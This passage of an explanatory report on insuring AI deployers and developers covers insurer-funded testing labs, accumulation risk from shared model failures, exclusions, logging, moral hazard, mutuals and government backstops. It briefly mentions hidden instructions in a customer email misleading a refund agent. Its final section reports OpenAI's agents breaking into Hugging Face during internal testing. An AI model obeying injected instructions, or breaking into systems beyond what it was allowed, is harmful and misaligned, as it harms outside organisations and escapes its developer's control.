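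Weil would instead rely on the compulsory liability insurance described earlier and let the insurers assess developers. The government would only set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent and followed the usual rules on conduct. Weil admits that this wouldn't produce premiums that reflect the risk of extreme catastrophes, because the losses would exceed anything an insurer could pay. For those risks, he wants public oversight and wants insurers to be required to disclose their assessments, with liability for false ones.

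He offers the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety as a model. American car insurers fund it to rate cars on things like how well they avoid hitting pedestrians. Carmakers don't choose the institute, and the insurers that pay for its work lose money if the ratings are misleading. A similar laboratory for AI could test widely used agents and publish the results. Sharing the cost would also help prevent insurers from benefiting for free from research that a competitor paid for.

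Weil contrasts this with Underwriters Laboratories, which manufacturers now pay to test their products. He thinks that arrangement works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might burn, so they want an honest test. But AI often harms people who had no say in the purchase. The retailer would lose money on wrong refunds, so it might insist on a rigorous audit of the support company. An employer buying a hiring tool has less reason to insist, because rejected applicants bear most of the harm from the tool's mistakes.

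The highway institute rates cars, though, not the people who drive them. Its closest equivalent for AI would rate agents and other AI systems. Car insurers judge drivers by their accidents and claims. To rate deployers as well, an AI laboratory funded by insurers would need similar records from them.

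## Failures that reach many deployers at once

Even an honest and accurate score for every deployer would leave out what insurers call accumulation risk, the chance that one cause produces losses at many insured organizations at once, because each score describes a single organization separately. Trout and colleagues report that three developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supply over 80% of business use. A faulty update from one of them could cause losses at thousands of well-run companies in the same week.

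### Why selling more policies doesn't help

Insurance normally works because most losses are unrelated. An insurer can't tell which house will burn down, but if it covers 10,000 houses in different towns, its average loss per house changes little from year to year.

In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu and colleagues show how a shared failure breaks this rule. In an ordinary year, each policy has its own unrelated losses. With probability q, a shared failure occurs and changes the expected loss on every policy. As the insurer sells more policies, the variance of its average loss per policy approaches:

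q × (1 − q) × (expected loss with the shared failure − expected loss without it)²

The formula doesn't include the number of policies. With enough customers, unrelated losses even out, so the average loss per customer is close to one figure in an ordinary year and a higher figure in a bad year. Adding customers doesn't help the insurer predict which kind of year it will get.

Suppose a shared failure has a 2% chance of happening each year and, if it happens, adds $100,000 to each policy's expected loss. The variance is 0.02 × 0.98 × $100,000², so the standard deviation, which measures how far results typically fall from the average, is $14,000. The table compares this with a case where each customer has an independent 2% chance of losing an extra $100,000, leaving out ordinary claims.

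| Policies sold | Standard deviation of the average loss, separate failures | Standard deviation of the average loss, one shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1,400 | $14,000 |
| 10,000 | $140 | $14,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $14 | $14,000 |

The extra risk costs an average of $2,000 per policy per year in both cases. An insurer that charged exactly that for the risk on 10,000 policies would collect $20 million a year. In the year of the shared failure, it would owe $1 billion, or 50 years of those premiums. Xu and colleagues conclude that even an insurer with accurate prices needs payout limits, reinsurance (insurance for insurers), exclusions or government support.

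Spreading customers among developers helps a little. If customers were split evenly among three developers whose failures were unrelated, the standard deviation would fall to about $8,100. The chance of at least one failure would rise to about 6% a year, but each failure would affect only a third of the customers.

A deployer score could undo this if it gave extra points for using the model with the best safety test results, because the highest-scoring companies would then tend to use the same model. An insurer that accepted only those companies would have fewer ordinary claims, but the standard deviation would move back toward $14,000.

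### Where shared failures come from

Accumulation risk comes from cloud providers and business applications as well as from developers. Trout and colleagues note that three cloud companies provide roughly 60% of the computing, storage and networking that agents run on. A fault in a widely used business application can also reach all its customers. For example, researchers found a flaw that could have leaked customer data from any company using Salesforce's Agentforce agents.

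Courts and governments can also cause failures that reach many deployers at once. One court ruling could make thousands of deployers liable for errors that nobody expected them to pay for. Unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring the US liability insurance market close to collapse in the 1980s. A government can also suspend everyone's access to a model, as the US did with Mythos 5.

Agents from different companies may also trigger failures in one another, much as trading programs have caused sudden crashes in share prices. Trout and colleagues doubt that more than 50 people in the world study this full-time.

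For now, insurers judge accumulation risk from AI, the risk that one fault causes many claims at once, to be low or manageable through exclusions. Each developer runs several kinds of model that fail in different ways, and most companies that build applications keep a backup with another developer. AI software also changes so quickly that a hidden fault has less time to cause claims than asbestos did. Insurers expect the risk to grow quickly as businesses give AI agents more important work. Nobody has the data to say whether the yearly chance of a serious shared failure is closer to 0.2% or 20%.

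### Excluding failures of the underlying model

Leung and colleagues checked whether the failure of a widely used model meets six conditions for an insurable risk. It doesn't meet three of them: customers' losses aren't independent, the total has no clear upper limit, and a premium that covered the worst case would cost more than customers would pay. Insurers cover hurricanes, which also hit many customers at once, but a hurricane's strength can be measured, and no similar scale exists for a model that has started giving bad answers. None of the 26 insurance products and exclusions in the study covers the combined losses of many policyholders from such a failure.

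Trout and colleagues therefore advise insurers to exclude losses caused by failures of the underlying model until they can price them. Such losses can accumulate, as when an update makes agents at 5,000 retailers invent refund policies. But an exclusion worded to include every error that starts in the model would also remove cover when one retailer's agent invents a refund policy once, which is the kind of isolated loss the retailer bought insurance for.

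An insurer could use a narrower exclusion that applies only when a developer's failure affects many companies, or it could cover such failures up to a lower limit. Leung and colleagues expect insurers to try both before anyone sets up a larger scheme.

Under any of these terms, somebody has to establish where the fault began. Suppose the retailer's agent refunds $4,000 on a $40 order. The model may have misread the order, but there are other possibilities:

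- The retailer's instructions told the agent to keep customers happy at almost any cost.
- The order database gave the wrong price.
- The retailer fine-tuned the model on inaccurate examples.
- The customer's email contained hidden instructions.

To choose between these, the insurer's investigator would want to run the same request on the model without the retailer's software around it. The investigator would also need the instructions in force that day, the fine-tuning data and a record of what the agent looked up. Trout and colleagues say the exclusion is effectively unenforceable without such records. Even good records may not settle the matter, because a model can answer the same request differently each time, the developer may have retired that version, and a web page that misled the agent may have changed.

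Trout and colleagues give no figure for how many deployers lack these logs. In the survey mentioned earlier, only one business in five had mature governance for its agents, which suggests that many lack them, although a company with weak governance could still keep good logs.

Deployers may have little reason to improve their logs. In American courts, an insurer generally has to prove that an exclusion applies, so a deployer with poor logs might be more likely to have its claim paid. Insurers could prevent this by making good logs a condition of cover and checking them before selling the policy.

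The policy also has to define what counts as one loss. Suppose a faulty update causes 200 wrong refunds of $500 each, and the retailer has a $2,000 deductible for each loss. The insurer pays $98,000 if the refunds count as one loss and nothing if they count as 200. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers counted as one event or two.

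### Controls that still help

A deployer can't make its developer less likely to fail, but it can reduce the loss from a failure. In the formula, the standard deviation is proportional to the extra loss per policy, so halving one halves the other. Good controls therefore still help an insurer in a shared failure.

Suppose the retailer's agent handles about 550 refund requests a day and the payment system blocks any refund over $500. If a faulty update made the agent approve every request at the maximum, the retailer could lose $275,000 in a day. If the payment system also stopped the agent after $20,000 of refunds in a day, and staff took two days to notice the problem, the loss would be at most $40,000. If all of an insurer's customers cut their extra loss from $100,000 to $40,000 in this way, the insurer's standard deviation would fall from $14,000 to $5,600.

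Different controls help with different failures.

| Shared failure | Backup model from another developer | Limits on what the agent can do | Staff who can do the work themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's service goes down | Keeps the agent working | Little help | Can handle urgent refunds |
| An update causes wrong refunds | Helps once somebody notices | Cap the loss from the start | May catch some errors |
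| A flaw affects software that both models use | Little help | Cap the loss | Can take over during repairs |
| A court makes deployers liable for more errors | Little help | Reduce future claims | Reduce future claims |

Limits on the agent are the most dependable of these because they work before anyone knows something is wrong. A second supplier helps most in an outage, which is obvious at once. Leung and colleagues warn that the second supplier's capacity has to be real rather than nominal. An agent whose instructions were written for one model may do badly on another, and an assessor could test this by asking the retailer to switch suppliers for an hour.

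Many companies might also need the same backup at the same time. If three developers each handled a third of all requests and one went down, the other two would each have to handle 50% more requests. The developers might also rent computers from the same cloud company. Trout and colleagues note that developers haven't yet shown that their services are as reliable as those of the big cloud companies. They add that most existing precautions protect one organization from overload but don't contain a wider failure.

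An insurer would therefore want a list of dependencies alongside each score, showing which models, cloud companies and outside tools the deployer relies on. According to Trout and colleagues, nobody systematically tracks how many agents rely on the same ones. Deployers may not know their own dependencies either. The law firm in the earlier example might not know whose model its contract reader uses, or whether the vendor has changed the model since the firm bought the tool.

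### When insurance makes companies more careful

Some failures would be too large for limits and backups to contain. Supporters of insurance hope that insurers will make such failures less likely by supervising the companies they cover. But insurance can also make a company less careful because the insurer will pay for its mistakes, a problem known as moral hazard.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, sets out when supervision is likely to outweigh moral hazard. AIUC, his employer, did not fund the research. The main conditions are:

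- Without insurance, the company would take too little care. It might be unable to pay for the harm, expect a government rescue or underestimate rare disasters.
- The harm is mainly accidental. Insurers have more trouble with crime.
- The law is clear about who must pay, preferably whether or not they were careless. Otherwise the insurer may find it cheaper to help its customers avoid blame than to help them prevent harm.
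- The insurer has a few large customers, so inspecting each one is worth the cost.
- The insurer specializes in the industry and has little competition. In a crowded market, a rival can offer a lower price to a customer that the first insurer has just made safer.
- The insurer knows that this kind of disaster is possible, even if it can't estimate the chance well.

Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Insurance seems to reduce large accidents, such as leaks from storage tanks. It appears to do little about small, frequent pollution, and may even make it worse.

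An ordinary deployer meets few of these conditions. The online retailer would be one of thousands of small policyholders, probably at a general insurer. It also has its own reasons to stop wrong refunds. Its insurer may price the risk well but do almost nothing to reduce it. Trout's example of a badly designed mandate is a law requiring many developers and deployers to buy modest cover for a wide range of harms, even though his employer would probably gain customers from such a law.

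### Harms larger than any company can pay for

The conditions fit the leading AI developers much better. There are only a few of them, and a catastrophe could cost far more than they own.

Suppose a developer has $5 billion in assets and a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the developer can lose only its $5 billion, so its expected loss is $5 million a year. A precaution that removed the risk for $15 million a year would, on average, save society $85 million a year after its cost but leave the developer $10 million a year worse off.

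If the law made the developer carry $20 billion of insurance, the insurer's expected claims would be $20 million a year. A developer that took the precaution could save about that much in premiums, so the precaution would pay for itself. This works only if the insurer can verify the precaution and lowers the premium. A precaution costing $30 million would still not be worthwhile for the developer, although it would be for society.

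Trout estimates that commercial insurers can cover at most about $20 billion. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that the COVID-19 pandemic caused over $10 trillion in direct health-related losses in the United States. If AI contributed to a pandemic on that scale, $20 billion would pay for about 0.2% of the losses. Insurance might still make a developer more careful, but most victims would need another source of compensation.

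### Mutual insurers and government backstops

Trout proposes that the law require only the leading developers to buy insurance, for at least about $2 billion each, and only against named catastrophes. Insurers usually exclude biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure, but these policies could not. Developers could not meet the requirement through a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company, because a captive would have little independence.

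He expects the ordinary market to fail at this size, since few insurers would offer much more than $500 million in coverage. The developers would then have to set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. If they couldn't agree on one, regulators could force insurance companies to cover them jointly, at a higher price.

American nuclear operators insure each other through a mutual. One operator's accident costs all the others money, so they have reason to watch each other, and they know more about reactors than an outside insurer would. An AI mutual could likewise borrow engineers from its members.

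However, a mutual that insures the whole industry can reduce claims by keeping the usual standard of care low, because courts often judge carelessness by comparing a company with the rest of its industry. This is one reason Trout prefers laws that make developers pay regardless of fault. A mutual would also have very few members to share a loss. With five members, a $20 billion accident would cost each $4 billion, and if they trained their models in similar ways, several might have accidents from the same cause.

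Trout and colleagues look to the government to cover losses beyond what a mutual could pay. They draw on the US system for nuclear accidents, in which ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about $13 billion more, and the government is responsible for the rest. The system has earned the government a modest surplus. A similar program for terrorism protects insurers without charging them in advance, and there is some evidence that it has encouraged carelessness. An AI version could charge developers for the protection and require security measures in return.

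Another option is the catastrophe bond, whose investors earn high interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Leung and colleagues point out that there is no agreed trigger for an AI catastrophe bond. The length of an outage is easy to measure, but a short outage could cause larger losses than a long one.

Leung and colleagues expect a government backstop to come last, because no AI disaster has yet forced politicians to act. Trout and colleagues want governments to act earlier. After the September 11 attacks, insurers withdrew terrorism cover, which grounded airlines and stopped large building projects until governments stepped in. Trout and colleagues also suggest that governments give insurers summary results from classified model tests, which no private assessor could produce. Insurers would therefore depend more on model scores and inspections of developers than on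 information from deployers when assessing the largest risks.

### Developers as their own deployers

Developers also use their own models, often before customers can. One of Trout's examples of a catastrophe is a model that commits major cybercrimes while its developer is still testing it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own testing. A scheme that scored only OpenAI's customers would have had nobody to assess for that incident, so a deployer score also has to cover how developers use their models internally.
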